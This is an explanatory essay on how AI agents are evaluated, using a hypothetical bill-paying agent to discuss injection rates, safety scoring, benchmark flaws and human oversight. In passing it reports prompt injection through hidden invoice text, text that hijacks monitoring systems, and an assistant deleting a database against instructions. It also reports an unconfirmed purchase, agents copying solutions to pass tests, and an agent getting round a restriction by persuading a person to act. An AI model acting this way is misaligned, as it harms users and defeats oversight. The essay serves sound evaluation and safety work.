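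In a prompt injection, an outsider hides instructions in material that the agent will read. A fraudster might put tiny white text in a PDF invoice telling the agent that the household has already approved the payee. Testers plant such instructions and count the runs in which the agent obeys them. This rate is harder to interpret than the others because an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt has a 1% chance of working and attempts are independent, an attacker who tries a hundred times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Attackers also drop methods that fail, so a rate measured with last year's attacks may understate the risk. Shavit and colleagues add that text that hijacks an agent may also hijack an AI system that monitors it, in which case nobody hears about the incident. They conceded in 2023 that none of their recommended practices covered protecting agents from hijacking.

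An agent can also exceed its authority without anyone wanting it to. Rabanser and colleagues mention an assistant from the programming-tools company Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it. To measure such behaviour on τ-bench, they had a language model read the full record of each run and look for four violations: unauthorised changes, wrong charges or refunds, failure to verify the customer's identity, and giving in to a customer who tries to get around the policy. The newest models broke these rules far less often than older ones. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation across all the models.

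Rabanser and colleagues weight each violation by severity, at 0.25 for low, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high. Their safety score is

safety = 1 − (share of runs with a violation × average severity of those violations)

Suppose the bill-paying agent commits three minor violations and one severe one, such as emptying the savings account, over 100 runs. The average severity is 0.44 and the score is 0.98. An agent with seven minor violations and no severe ones over 100 runs gets exactly the same score. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability score because averaging could let good results elsewhere hide a rare disaster. The same reasoning supports reporting severe violations as a separate count.

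Finally, testers can check whether the agent asks for approval before a consequential step. Rabanser and colleagues cite a purchase that OpenAI's Operator, an early agent for using websites, made without the user's confirmation. A useful test includes steps that need approval and steps that don't. Suppose the bill-paying agent asks in 47 of 50 runs with a new payee and in 30 of 50 runs with familiar payees and ordinary amounts. The first result is fairly good, but the unnecessary questions in the second are also a safety problem. Shavit and colleagues warn that people who must approve many decisions have to make each one quickly and can end up approving them without real review.

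The last two measures require testers to look at how the agent reached its result. This is compatible with Anthropic's advice to grade what an agent produced and not the path it took, if testers leave the route open and prohibit particular steps. Anthropic gives this advice because agents often find valid routes that the test's designers never considered. The bill-paying agent may read the emails in any order and check the account balance as often as it likes, but it must not pay a new payee without asking. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that grading only results can miss violations. In their test, an agent that issues a return without the customer's confirmation can still pass, although it has broken the shop's policy. OpenAI's *Evaluate agent workflows*, a guide for companies that build agents, similarly suggests checking the record of a run to see whether the agent picked the right tool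 and whether it violated an instruction or safety policy.

Checks on the agent's own steps can still miss some evasions. Shavit and colleagues describe an agent that is not allowed to take a certain action but is allowed to send email, so it persuades a person to take the action for it.

### What a clean record can prove

If the bill-paying agent completes 300 test runs without a forbidden payment, testers can say with 95% confidence that its true rate of forbidden payments is below about 1%. At a rate of 1%, the chance of 300 clean runs would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. The testers cannot rule out a rate just under 1%, at which a product handling ten million tasks would make about 100,000 forbidden payments. As a rule of thumb, the upper limit after n clean runs is 3/n, so ruling out a rate of one in a million takes about three million clean runs.

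Other industries aim for very low failure rates. Rabanser and colleagues cite the US aviation regulator's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, and an industrial standard whose strictest level requires a probability of dangerous failure below one in 100,000. To show by testing alone that an agent meets that level, a developer would need about 300,000 runs without a dangerous failure. These would cost about $183,000 at τ-bench's 2024 prices. A large AI company could easily pay that, but writing enough different tasks would be harder.

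Repeating a small number of tasks doesn't solve the problem, because the rule of thumb assumes the runs are independent. If the 300 runs cover 30 invoices ten times each, and the agent tends to treat the same invoice the same way every time, the testers have closer to 30 observations than 300. The upper limit is then nearly 10%.

A small number of failures also leaves the true failure rate uncertain. The agent that paid six of 200 fake invoices failed 3% of the time, but that result is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 6%. If next month's version pays nine, its makers cannot tell from these tests whether it has got worse.

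Testers can learn more from the same number of runs by concentrating on dangerous situations, as Shavit and colleagues recommend for financial transactions. Suppose that each of the 300 clean runs contained a fake invoice, and that in real homes one task in a thousand involves a fake. The upper limit of 1% then applies only to those tasks, and the limit over ten million tasks falls from 100,000 bad payments to 100. The figure of one in a thousand has to come from outside the test, from banks or from the records of real households, and it could rise as fraudsters adapt to agents.

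### The developers' argument

To judge whether an agent is suitable for a task, Shavit and colleagues propose first testing it on each part of the job. They describe an early OpenAI customer that was building an agent to fix problems with Amazon's cloud services. The company tested information gathering, calculation and reasoning separately. An agent that does each part reliably may still fail when it has to combine them, so the deployer should also test it from start to finish, in conditions as close as possible to those of actual use. Shavit and colleagues present this as the best method available, and they list what counts as "sufficient" evaluation among their open questions.

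More recent guidance makes stronger claims for testing. OpenAI's *Evaluation best practices* defines evaluations as structured tests of a model's performance and calls them one of the only ways to improve systems built on language models. The guide to agent workflows advises developers to start by reading and grading the records of a few runs, then move to a fixed dataset once they know what good work looks like. Anthropic suggests that 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures are enough to start, because early changes to an agent tend to have large effects.

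When users complain that an agent has got worse, a team without a fixed set of test tasks can't tell a real decline from chance, which Anthropic describes as "flying blind". A team with a test set can rerun it after every change and drop harmful changes before they reach customers. When a better model comes out, Anthropic says, teams with tests can switch to it in days, while others need weeks of checking. Once an agent passes a set of difficult tasks nearly every time, the team can keep those tasks as a regression suite. The pass rate should stay close to 100%, so a drop warns the team that something has broken.

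Developers can do all of this before release, in a mock bank where a payment to a fraudster loses no real money. Controlled tests also make the cause of a failure easier to find. When households in the earlier example approved requests faster after six months, the logs could not show why. In a test, the developer can change one component and hold the rest constant. Yao and colleagues removed the written policy from the agent's instructions and ran the tasks again. On the airline tasks, GPT-4o's success rate dropped by 22 percentage points, which is good evidence that it had been using the policy. On the shop tasks, it dropped by only about four. Most of its success there seems to have come from common sense, so the shop score is weak evidence that the agent follows rules.

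Developers can also use the records of failed runs to find out what to fix. Yao and colleagues read through 40 failures in the shop and traced four to flaws in the customers' instructions. Of the other 36, 55% involved wrong details or information, such as picking the wrong lamp from a long inventory. In 25% the agent misunderstood the rules, and in 19% it completed only part of a longer request. Each problem needs a different fix. For example, an app company could give the agent a better search tool to address the wrong details, and have it keep a list of what the customer has asked for to address the incomplete requests.

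### Limiting risk by showing inability

Some harms require an ability that the agent may not have. Shavit and colleagues suggest that developers of the most advanced models test whether a system could help with cyberattacks or produce propaganda tailored to individuals. If a model fails at every stage of a cyberattack, even with good tools and expert help, then no user can make it carry one out. A developer who can show this does not need to predict who will use the system or how. None of the user studies described earlier can support such a broad conclusion, and I think this is the best argument for testing systems on their own.

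This argument covers only harms that need an ability the product lacks. The bill-paying agent must be able to send money, so it can also send money to a fraudster. Its makers can enforce the $300 limit in the scaffold and then test whether it holds. Evidence of inability also goes out of date, because a model that fails today may succeed next year with better tools, even if the model itself hasn't changed.

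### Society-wide effects in the 2023 paper

Shavit and colleagues also discuss harms that no test of a single agent would reveal. One is an adoption race, in which companies deploy agents without proper checks for fear that rivals will do so first. They point out that such a race can start because agents succeed on average but fail in rare, important cases that competitors under pressure may overlook. They also expect that some workers will lose their jobs and that the benefits of agents will spread unevenly. Agents could upset the balance between attackers and defenders, for example by making cyberattacks cheap to launch while defence still depends on people.

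Their last concern is correlated failure, when many agents built on similar models fail together. A company whose loan-approval chatbot fails 1% of the time might employ a few people to handle those cases. But if a shared fault took down every chatbot at once, loan approval would stop. The company could not have foreseen this from its 99% success rate, which does not measure whether failures happen one at a time or all together.

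Shavit and colleagues say that fully addressing these effects will require measures beyond the practices in their paper, such as cooperation across the industry. They do not propose a way to measure the effects. They call for "visibility and monitoring" across agents to catch large-scale failures as they emerge, and advise watching for shifts in the balance between attack and defence, but they name no indicator, data source or body to do the work. OpenAI's paper and the Google DeepMind framework agree that effects on society matter, but differ over whether evaluators should try to measure them.

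### When the test itself is wrong

Repeatable tests are useful only if their tasks and graders are sound, and developers' own audits have found serious faults in some of the most popular tests.

SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI published in August 2024, gives an agent a reported problem from a real software project. The agent passes if its fix satisfies the project's tests without breaking anything else. OpenAI created the benchmark to fix flaws in an earlier version, and scores on it became standard in announcements of new models. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* recommended that developers stop relying on it. Some of the problems had ended up in models' training data. OpenAI also audited 138 of the problems that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% had tests that rejected correct solutions.

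That is about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, or 16%, so a model that had never seen the answers would be unlikely to score much above 84%. Anthropic reports that leading models had already passed 80%. At that level, a higher score could mean that a model programs better or that it has memorized more of the answers.

OpenAI recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, as the replacement, but withdrew the recommendation after its own audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* attributes the problem to how the benchmark's makers took tasks from real projects, which left some too strict, too vague or misleading. An independent audit, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, put the share of unsolvable tasks at 15% to 24%. Some tests accepted only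 code that used the exact names the original programmers had chosen, which an agent could only guess or remember. The two estimates differ partly because a task can be broken without being unsolvable.

τ-bench has had similar trouble. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks, because other researchers had found errors in the remaining 24. On the sound tasks, accuracy rose for every model. The agents also looked better at judging their own chances, since a wrong answer key makes an agent that is confident and right look overconfident.

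The audits count both for and against this kind of testing. Anyone with the tasks and run records can check the scores, which is how the faults were found, and few user studies are as open to inspection. But people relied on these scores for months or years before the audits.

### Scoring choices that change the result

Even with sound tasks, testers have to decide what to do about cheating. According to The Decoder, Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, dropped SWE-bench Pro after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' change histories. Anthropic has seen Claude gain an advantage on some internal tests by reading what earlier runs had left behind.

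Suppose an agent passes 60 of 100 tasks, but 15 of those passes came from copying. Its success rate is 60% if the testers count the copied solutions as successes, 45% if they count them as failures, and 53% (45 of 85) if they discard those runs. Each choice is reasonable. The 60% includes the agent's skill at finding shortcuts, the 45% assumes that the agent could not have done the copied tasks itself, and the 53% assumes that it would have done about as well on them as on the others. Publishing only one figure would hide the choice. The copying may also be a warning, because an agent that looks for ways around a test might look for ways around a spending limit.

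Partial credit can change a result just as much. τ-bench's grader fails a run for any error. Anthropic recommends giving some credit for partial progress, for example when a support agent identifies the problem and verifies the customer but does not complete the refund. Suppose the bill-paying agent has ten bills to pay and gets each one right 95% of the time. It scores 95% with partial credit, but only 60% if it must get all ten right. If its makers raise the accuracy on each bill to 99%, the partial-credit score rises by four points and the all-or-nothing score by 30. Partial credit probably suits a household with ten separate bills, since nine correct payments are worth having. It is a poor way to score harmful actions, because nine correct payments do not make up for sending the tenth to a fraudster.

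Graders can reward the wrong behaviour. Anthropic describes tasks from METR, a research organisation that measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete. The tasks asked agents to reach a stated score, but the grader required them to exceed it. Models that followed the instruction therefore failed and did worse than models that ignored it.

An agent's score also depends on its scaffold and on flaws in the test. On CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published scientific results, Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42%. An Anthropic researcher found that the grader rejected 96.12 when the expected answer was 96.124991…, that some task descriptions were ambiguous, and that some results were impossible to reproduce exactly. With these problems fixed and a less restrictive scaffold, the model scored 95%.

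For a company choosing a model, an error like that means a missed opportunity, but it is more dangerous in an argument from inability, where a low score is the evidence of safety. OpenAI warns, in discussing its coding audits, that flawed evaluations can misrepresent the safety case for a model. A developer therefore has to show that the tasks were solvable, that the grader would have recognised success, and that the agent had the best tools available before concluding that the agent cannot carry out a cyberattack. For ordinary tasks, Anthropic advises testers to suspect the task first when a capable model fails it in every one of many runs, and the same advice applies here.

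## What each method can and cannot measure

Even if a test's tasks and grader have no faults, the test can detect only some kinds of failure. The table below shows what each kind of evaluation, if done well, could reveal about six things that could go wrong for households with the bill-paying agent. The capability layer overlaps with task testing, so its column lists what evaluators might add by examining the model itself.

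| Risk | Task and harmful-action tests | Capability layer | Human interaction layer | Systemic impact layer | What all of them miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong payment | How often the agent pays the wrong payee or amount | Which invoices the model misreads, such as photographs | Whether the household notices the mistake | Disputed payments and late fees across all users | Mistakes that nobody thought to test for and no household notices |
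| Obeying a malicious email | How often known attacks work | New tricks that red teamers find | Whether people spot a fake that the agent passes on to them | Whether fraudsters send more fakes once agents are common | Attacks that nobody has invented yet |
| Approval without reading | Whether the agent asks when it should | Whether its requests describe the bill accurately | How many planted errors people approve, and whether the number grows over months | Losses from frauds that a person approved | Why a person approved a genuine bill quickly |
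| Worse service for some users | Success by language or type of bill, if testers report it | Gaps in the training data | Whether older or disabled users get the same results | Whether late fees fall more heavily on some groups | Gaps between groups that nobody records |
| Lost ability to manage one's own money | Nothing | Nothing directly | Whether people can still budget unaided after a year | Changes in financial skills across the population | How a particular person would have managed without the agent |
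| Many agents failing together | An average that does not depend on whether failures coincide | Whether different products fail on the same invoices | How people cope when the agent stops working | How many homes depend on one model, and the damage after a failure | Shared faults that nothing has triggered yet |

Task tests work best for wrong payments and malicious emails, because both leave a record in the mock bank. A good average can hide worse service for some users. If 950 of 1,000 test bills are in English and the agent gets 98% of those right, it can fail on 30% of the 50 Portuguese bills and still score 96.6%. Testers would find this gap if they reported each language separately. They would be less likely to find that blind customers struggle with the approval screen, because a simulated user doesn't have to look at it.

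A task-success test cannot show that a parent who uses an agent is forgetting how to manage money, because no person takes part and testers reset everything after each run. Studies with people can show this only if they measure the parent's own ability. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns that people's scores may rise in a trial because they have an AI tool, even if their own ability hasn't improved. Researchers who tested a parent's budgeting while the agent was running would mostly be testing the agent. They would have to test the parent with the agent switched off and compare the result with that of similar parents who never had one.

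### Errors that nobody catches

Suppose that a group of households has told the agent to ask before every payment. A wrong payment then goes through only if the agent makes a mistake and the person fails to notice it:

uncaught errors = payments × the agent's error rate × the share of errors the person misses

In an illustrative example, the old version of an agent makes mistakes in 2% of 1,000 payments, and people miss 20% of those mistakes. The new version makes mistakes in only 1%, but people have come to trust it and miss 70% of them.

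Old version: 1,000 × 0.02 × 0.20 = 4

New version: 1,000 × 0.01 × 0.70 = 7

Seven wrong payments now go through where four did before, even though the task success rate has risen from 98% to 99%. A developer who relied on the success rate would still release the new version. Halving the error rate reduces how many wrong payments go through only if the share of errors that people miss less than doubles. Here, that share would have had to stay below 40%.

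Task tests measure the error rate. Experiments at the human interaction layer measure the share of errors that people miss. Usage records show the number of payments, which can also change because people who trust an agent may give it more of their bills. At 2,000 payments, the new version would let 14 errors through. A study of users alone could be as misleading as the task score. It would show that people's attention had dropped sharply, but if the new version made mistakes in only 0.2% of payments, fewer than two errors per 1,000 payments would get through even if people missed 70% of them.

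The jump from 20% to 70% is invented, but there are reasons to expect some increase. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) cites research on experienced developers who assume that an agent's code is correct if it passes the tests. A better agent also probably stops making obvious mistakes first, such as paying $1,400 for a $140 bill, leaving ones that are harder to spot. People could then miss a larger share of the mistakes even if they read just as carefully, and researchers who planted the old mistakes in their experiment would underestimate that share.

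*Design Principles for Human-Agent Interaction* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) draws 14 principles from 106 papers on how people work with agents. One is to put consistent behaviour ahead of accuracy, because people can adapt to predictable errors but not to random ones. So a household may do better with an agent that always misreads photos of the dentist's bills than with one that makes half as many mistakes but in unpredictable places.

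*Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (Radpour, 2026) uses a similar multiplication to reach a more hopeful conclusion about an AI system that warns laboratory workers about hazards. If a worker catches 80% of hazards and the system catches 70%, both miss only 6% (0.2 × 0.3), provided that their errors are unrelated. For a tired worker who catches half, the system reduces the share of missed hazards from 50% to 15%. Because a model that scores below 70% could still make a laboratory safer, Radpour objects to a benchmark whose makers judged models unsafe for laboratories on the basis of such scores.

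The argument would also apply to a household that paid its own bills and used an AI system only to flag suspicious invoices. The parent might read less carefully because of the flags, but if the system caught 70% of fakes, the parent's own catch rate would have to fall from 80% to below about 33% before the two together missed more than the parent used to miss alone. The bill-paying agent is in a weaker position because it adds mistakes of its own, and its requests for approval imply that the bill is fine. Radpour also regards uncritical deference as the most dangerous case, since the person then repeats the system's errors.

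### One fault in a million homes

The formula gives an average, and two very different years can have the same average. Suppose a million households use the agent and each agent makes one payment on each of 100 days. At an error rate of 1%, they make a million wrong payments over the year. If the mistakes are unrelated, about 10,000 happen on each payment day, rarely varying by more than 200. At $140 each, $1.4 million is paid in error per payment day, and banks deal with the disputes as they come in.

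Now suppose every agent works perfectly on 99 of the days, but on the other day a change in the electricity company's invoices leads all of them to pay the wrong account. The error rate is still 1% and the average household still has one wrong payment, but $140 million goes missing in a morning and the electricity company receives nothing from a million customers.

Most real cases would fall somewhere between these two. If n agents each make one payment with error rate p, and the errors of any two agents have correlation ρ, the variance of the day's total is

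n × p × (1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1) × ρ]

If a million agents each have a 1% error rate and their errors are uncorrelated, the standard deviation of the total number of errors is about 100. With a correlation of 0.01, it is about 10,000, as large as the average total. Testers who compared two products on 200 invoices could not tell a correlation that small from zero.

A developer or regulator could detect a strong shared weakness by comparing products' results for each invoice, and they usually have the data. If two products each paid six of the same 200 fake invoices and their failures were unrelated, there would be only about a one-in-six chance that they had even one fake in common. Four in common would therefore be good evidence of a shared weakness.

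Weidinger and colleagues place "algorithmic monocultures", in which everybody relies on the same few systems, at the systemic impact layer. For payments, a regulator would want to know how many homes depend on the same model, which tests of any one product cannot show. That number would not predict which fault will occur, or when. Simultaneous failures are easier to notice than scattered ones. A million missing electricity payments would be in the news by the afternoon, while many of the scattered errors might never be discovered.

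### Defining harm before scoring it

Evaluators have to agree on what to count before they can fill in any cell of the table. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* that machine learning researchers often skip this step. They adapt a four-level framework from the social sciences. The background concept is everything that people might mean by a word such as "overreliance". The systematised concept is an explicit definition that connects the word to things we can observe. Measurement instruments are the procedures that produce numbers, such as scoring rules and annotator instructions, and the measurements are the numbers themselves.

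For the household, a systematised concept of overreliance might be "approving a request that contains an error visible on the screen". The instrument could be 20 planted errors among a few months of genuine requests. If the parent approved 14 of them, the measurement would be 70%. A consumer group could object that the definition leaves out genuine bills approved unread. A statistician could accept the definition but object that the planted errors were too easy to spot. Wallach and colleagues want to separate disputes about definitions from disputes about instruments, so that outsiders can join the debate over definitions.

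If a test doesn't explicitly define what it measures, whoever does the scoring has to supply a definition. Wallach and colleagues give the example of StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used tests of stereotyping. Both describe stereotypes only in general terms, so the crowdworkers had to decide for themselves whether, for instance, a factually true generalisation about a group counts as a stereotype.

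"Harmful action" has the same problem. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) reports that evaluations tend to blur "harms" and "wrongs". Paying the plumber's genuine invoice without approval is a wrong that costs the household nothing, so a harmful-action rate that includes such cases measures something different from the amount of money lost. Similarly, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that two attack success rates are comparable only if they estimate the same underlying quantity and measure it validly.

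Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 for safety and 17 for capabilities, and grouped the benchmarks by what their makers said they measured. If two benchmarks measure the same thing, they should rank the models in a similar order. Safety benchmarks with the same label often ranked them differently. Capability benchmarks had the opposite problem. Rankings on tests of "reasoning" and "knowledge" agreed about as well across the two labels as within each. Rankings on one measure from BBQ, a test of bias, matched rankings on the reasoning tests better than those on the other bias tests. It is often the only bias result companies report when they release a model.

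Two safety benchmarks can disagree without either being bad, since they may rest on different but reasonable definitions. Desai and colleagues excluded benchmarks with more than one turn of interaction, so their results do not cover agent tests. A test of whether $140 reached the electricity company would probably do better than the safety benchmarks they studied, but a test of whether an agent is "safe with money" might not.

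### Replies to the critique

Wallach and colleagues answer several objections they have heard in conversation. One is that existing evaluations more or less work and everybody uses them. They reply that this is no longer enough now that so many people use the systems. Another is that developers already check their instruments against labelled examples. They reply that this is a narrow test of validity and that the labels may be wrong. I think the second objection has some force for bill payments, where a bank record is about as good a label as anyone could want, but much less for overreliance, where people disagree about the right label.

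Part of the disagreement comes from different meanings of "validity". According to *Measuring the Machine* (2026), social scientists ask whether a test captures the concept it is meant to measure, while computer scientists tend to ask whether a system meets a predefined metric without interference from noise. A grader that reliably checks the wrong thing would count as valid by the second standard.

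*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) argues that borrowing from the social sciences will help only if researchers apply the formal models of measurement theory to their results. Desai and colleagues used one such model, from psychological testing, to check whether a single underlying trait predicted language models' answers on two benchmarks as well as two separate traits did.

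*Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) points out that no universal checklist establishes validity, and that a researcher has to show that the trait being tested actually causes the score. This is easier with AI systems than with people because researchers can intervene directly. For example, a tester could take a genuine invoice, change only the account number, and see whether the agent stops the payment. If it doesn't, any good score it earned on fake invoices came from some clue other than the account number.

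*The Benchmark Trap* (2026) goes further and concludes that many benchmarks are largely useless because they lack evidence of validity. That seems too strong for tests whose result a program can check directly. The criticism is fairer for benchmarks with broad names and loose definitions, which are common. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), by Bean and colleagues, reviewed 445 papers on benchmarks. According to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), the review found many contested or unclear definitions, and only 16% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

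### Are measures of people and society any better?

Measures at the outer layers have a similar problem with definitions. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments on whether people accept an AI system's advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. The experiments used three competing definitions of appropriate reliance, which the review calls the traditional view (ten studies), the "appropriateness" view (ten) and the "dominance" view (two).

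Suppose a parent judges ten fake invoices, first alone and then after the agent has wrongly called each one genuine. Alone, the parent approves six. After hearing from the agent, the parent approves the same six and two more.

- On the traditional view, accepting any wrong advice is overreliance, so the rate is 80%.
- The appropriateness view considers only the four fakes that the parent had recognised. The agent changed the parent's mind on two of them, or 50%.
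- The dominance view keeps all ten but reserves the term "over-reliance" for the two mistakes that the agent caused, or 20%.

A developer could truthfully report any of these figures. The two newer measures require people to make a judgement before they see the advice, and 20 of the 22 studies included this step. A parent who approves requests on a phone never makes that first judgement, so researchers could not calculate either measure from ordinary use of the product. Most participants were novices, so the results may not hold for people who know the task well.

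Oversight is just as hard to measure. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks with a coding agent and planted defects that the required checks did not catch. In 65 of 71 tasks with such a defect, participants did at least one further check, but they fixed the defect in only 28. Even when they failed, they usually rated their confidence at four or five out of five. Logging activity or asking about confidence would therefore have suggested much better oversight than counting the defects people fixed.

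Usage records also need definitions. *Adoption Telemetry* (2026) describes a way to judge from these records how far a company's staff have adopted AI. It treats three active weeks as the start of recurring use, and a 60% share of multi-step work as a sign that AI has become part of people's workflow. According to the paper, these thresholds are proposed defaults that nobody has yet checked against people's later behavior.

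At the systemic impact layer, money lost to invoice fraud is fairly easy to define, although somebody has to decide whether a payment that the household approved counts. Trust in banks is much harder to define. *The Measurement Revolution?* (2026) similarly says that researchers need written criteria for what counts as an expression of economic policy uncertainty.

How hard something is to measure depends more on the concept than on the layer. It is nearly as easy to tell whether a person approved a planted error as whether a payment arrived, but "trust" and "safety" are vague at any layer. In practice, flaws are easier to find in benchmarks. Desai and colleagues could run 56 benchmarks on the same 53 models and see where the results conflicted. The experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used different tasks, participants and AI systems, so when two results conflict, it is hard to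 know whether the definition is the cause.

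## Do tests of the agent alone predict what happens with people?

If a task test predicts how an agent will do in people's homes, a developer who can rerun the test overnight has little reason to spend months on a user study of the human interaction layer. Weidinger and colleagues expect such predictions to fail because harm depends on what people do with a system, and the formula for uncaught errors shows one way this could happen. To find out whether it does, researchers have to measure a system on its own and again with people.

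Test scores can differ widely from success rates with people and still rank agents in the right order. Suppose three bill-paying agents complete 80%, 90% and 95% of tasks in a mock bank, but only 60%, 70% and 75% when households use them. Each score is 20 points too high, but a developer who picks the top scorer still gets the best agent. If the household figures were 60%, 75% and 70%, the developer would release the second-best agent. Most of the studies so far show how far scores differ from results with people, but few can show whether the scores rank agents correctly.

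### Chatbots that know the answer

*Exploring patient trust in clinical advice from AI-driven LLMs like ChatGPT* (2024, since updated) reports a large randomised study by Bean and colleagues. In it, 1,298 members of the public worked through ten medical scenarios, some with the help of one of three language models and some without. The models had performed strongly on their own, but people who used them were no better than the control group at choosing what to do, such as whether to see a doctor, and were worse at identifying the relevant conditions. The study tested chatbots, which give advice but take no action.

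Bean and colleagues traced the gap to the conversations, in which people and models exchanged incomplete information and people had trouble using the models' suggestions. Similarly, a parent might ask a chatbot whether a gas bill looks genuine without mentioning that the account number has changed. The chatbot may then give an answer that makes sense given what it was told but is wrong about the bill.

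A 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues found a similar gap among experts. Fifty physicians diagnosed cases with or without a language model, and access to it did not significantly improve their reasoning, although the model did well alone. A trial of that size could easily miss a modest benefit. Bean's study is also limited, because members of the public made decisions about invented illnesses and may take more care over their own.

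Both results may no longer hold for newer chatbots. More medical knowledge would probably not help much, since the models already had plenty. A chatbot that asked about missing symptoms might help, but a test that supplies every symptom at the start would not measure that skill.

Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Interactive Evaluations for Interaction Harms in Human-AI Systems*, explain why tests of outputs can miss harm. A grader can detect manipulative language in a chatbot's answer but can't tell from the answer whether it changed anyone's decision. Some harms also build up over many answers that each look harmless. For the bill-paying agent, a tester could count how many approval requests use pressure, such as "Approve now to avoid disconnection". To learn whether that count predicts harm, researchers would have to show people requests with and without the pressure and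 compare how many fake bills they approve. The count could easily be a poor predictor, because one well-timed request may influence people more than twenty clumsy ones.

### Developers and coding agents

The best evidence on agents comes from programming. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial that METR ran with 16 developers. The developers listed real tasks from software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The researchers then randomly allowed or forbade AI tools for each of the 246 tasks, with equal probability. When AI was allowed, most developers chose Cursor Pro, a code editor with an agent that searches and edits files and runs commands, together with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They could also use an ordinary chatbot or no AI, so the trial measured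 the effect of having the tools available.

Developers took 19% longer to finish tasks when they could use AI. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted time savings of nearly 40%.

For its *Research Update* (2025), METR then had an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 tasks alone, drawn from two of the trial's projects. On average, 38% of its attempts passed the tests that the human developers had written, with a margin of error of 19 points either way. METR's staff read 15 of the submissions, four of which had passed. A maintainer could not have added any of the 15 to the project without substantial further work. All four that passed lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had inadequate documentation.

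The staff estimated that fixing a submission would take 42 minutes on average, while the original developers had needed about 78 minutes for each job. Developers in the trial were slower with AI, even though these figures suggest that letting the agent try first would cut their time almost in half. The estimates may be too low, since they were rough and the reviewers were not the projects' maintainers. Some of the gap probably also comes from the time developers spent instructing the agent and checking its work, which a test of the agent alone leaves out.

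Becker and colleagues studied developers who were experts on large, mature projects with strict standards, where any outsider would struggle to help. They do not claim that AI slows programmers in general, and of the 21 possible explanations they examined for the slowdown, they found evidence for five.

METR (2026) also concluded that project maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written contributions that had passed SWE-bench Verified's tests, even after allowing for inconsistency in the maintainers' decisions. According to The Decoder, four maintainers of three projects reviewed 296 AI-written contributions. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025. Unlike human programmers, they had no chance to revise their work after criticism, so METR does not treat the result as a fundamental limit on their ability.

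Zhu and colleagues cite this result to argue that developers should not judge agents on solo task scores alone. It supports that conclusion only indirectly, because the maintainers were reviewing finished code and nobody was working with the agent. The scores could also still rank agents correctly. If maintainers rejected half of every agent's passing work, an agent that scored 80% would produce usable code 40% of the time, and one that scored 60% would do so 30% of the time.

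### A slowdown that may have gone

In August 2025, METR (2026) began a second experiment with newer tools. It covered 57 developers, ten of them from the original trial, and more than 800 jobs. For the ten returning developers, jobs now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the new recruits, the estimate was 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include no difference.

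METR considers these results only very weak evidence, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. These were probably the tasks on which AI would have saved the most time. One developer completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and people who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long each task had taken. METR believes the true time saving was probably larger than its estimates.

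The 2025 slowdown is therefore poor evidence about today's agents. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, describes the follow-up estimate for the original group as "essentially unchanged". Its size was similar, but it went from 19% slower to 18% faster, and the review does not seem to account for this reversal.

Zhu and colleagues report that the top score on SWE-bench Verified rose from about 20% in August 2024 to over 90% within eighteen months. The estimated effect on working time also improved, which gives developers some support. Scores and outcomes may well move together over time, even if flaws in the benchmark caused part of the rise in scores. But the scores would still have misled a company deciding in early 2025 whether to buy these tools for its experts, because they were already rising and the time savings had not arrived.

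### Records of ordinary use

Passive monitoring avoids the artificial setting of an experiment but seldom reveals causes. Ibrahim and colleagues add that large sets of usage records can reveal rare events that a small experiment would miss, but that companies own most of the records and reading them raises privacy concerns. Researchers can learn more by linking the records to what happens to the people in them. Ibrahim and colleagues cite research that paired an analysis of millions of ChatGPT conversations with repeated surveys of the same users about their emotional well-being.

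The app company behind the bill-paying agent could count how often households approve its requests, how often they interrupt it, and how long it works before it needs them. Fewer interruptions, like the faster approvals in the sixth month of use, could have several explanations. For example, households may have taken the difficult bills back. To tell these explanations apart, the company could track disputed payments and the kinds of bills people hand over, or occasionally plant a harmless error and see who catches it.

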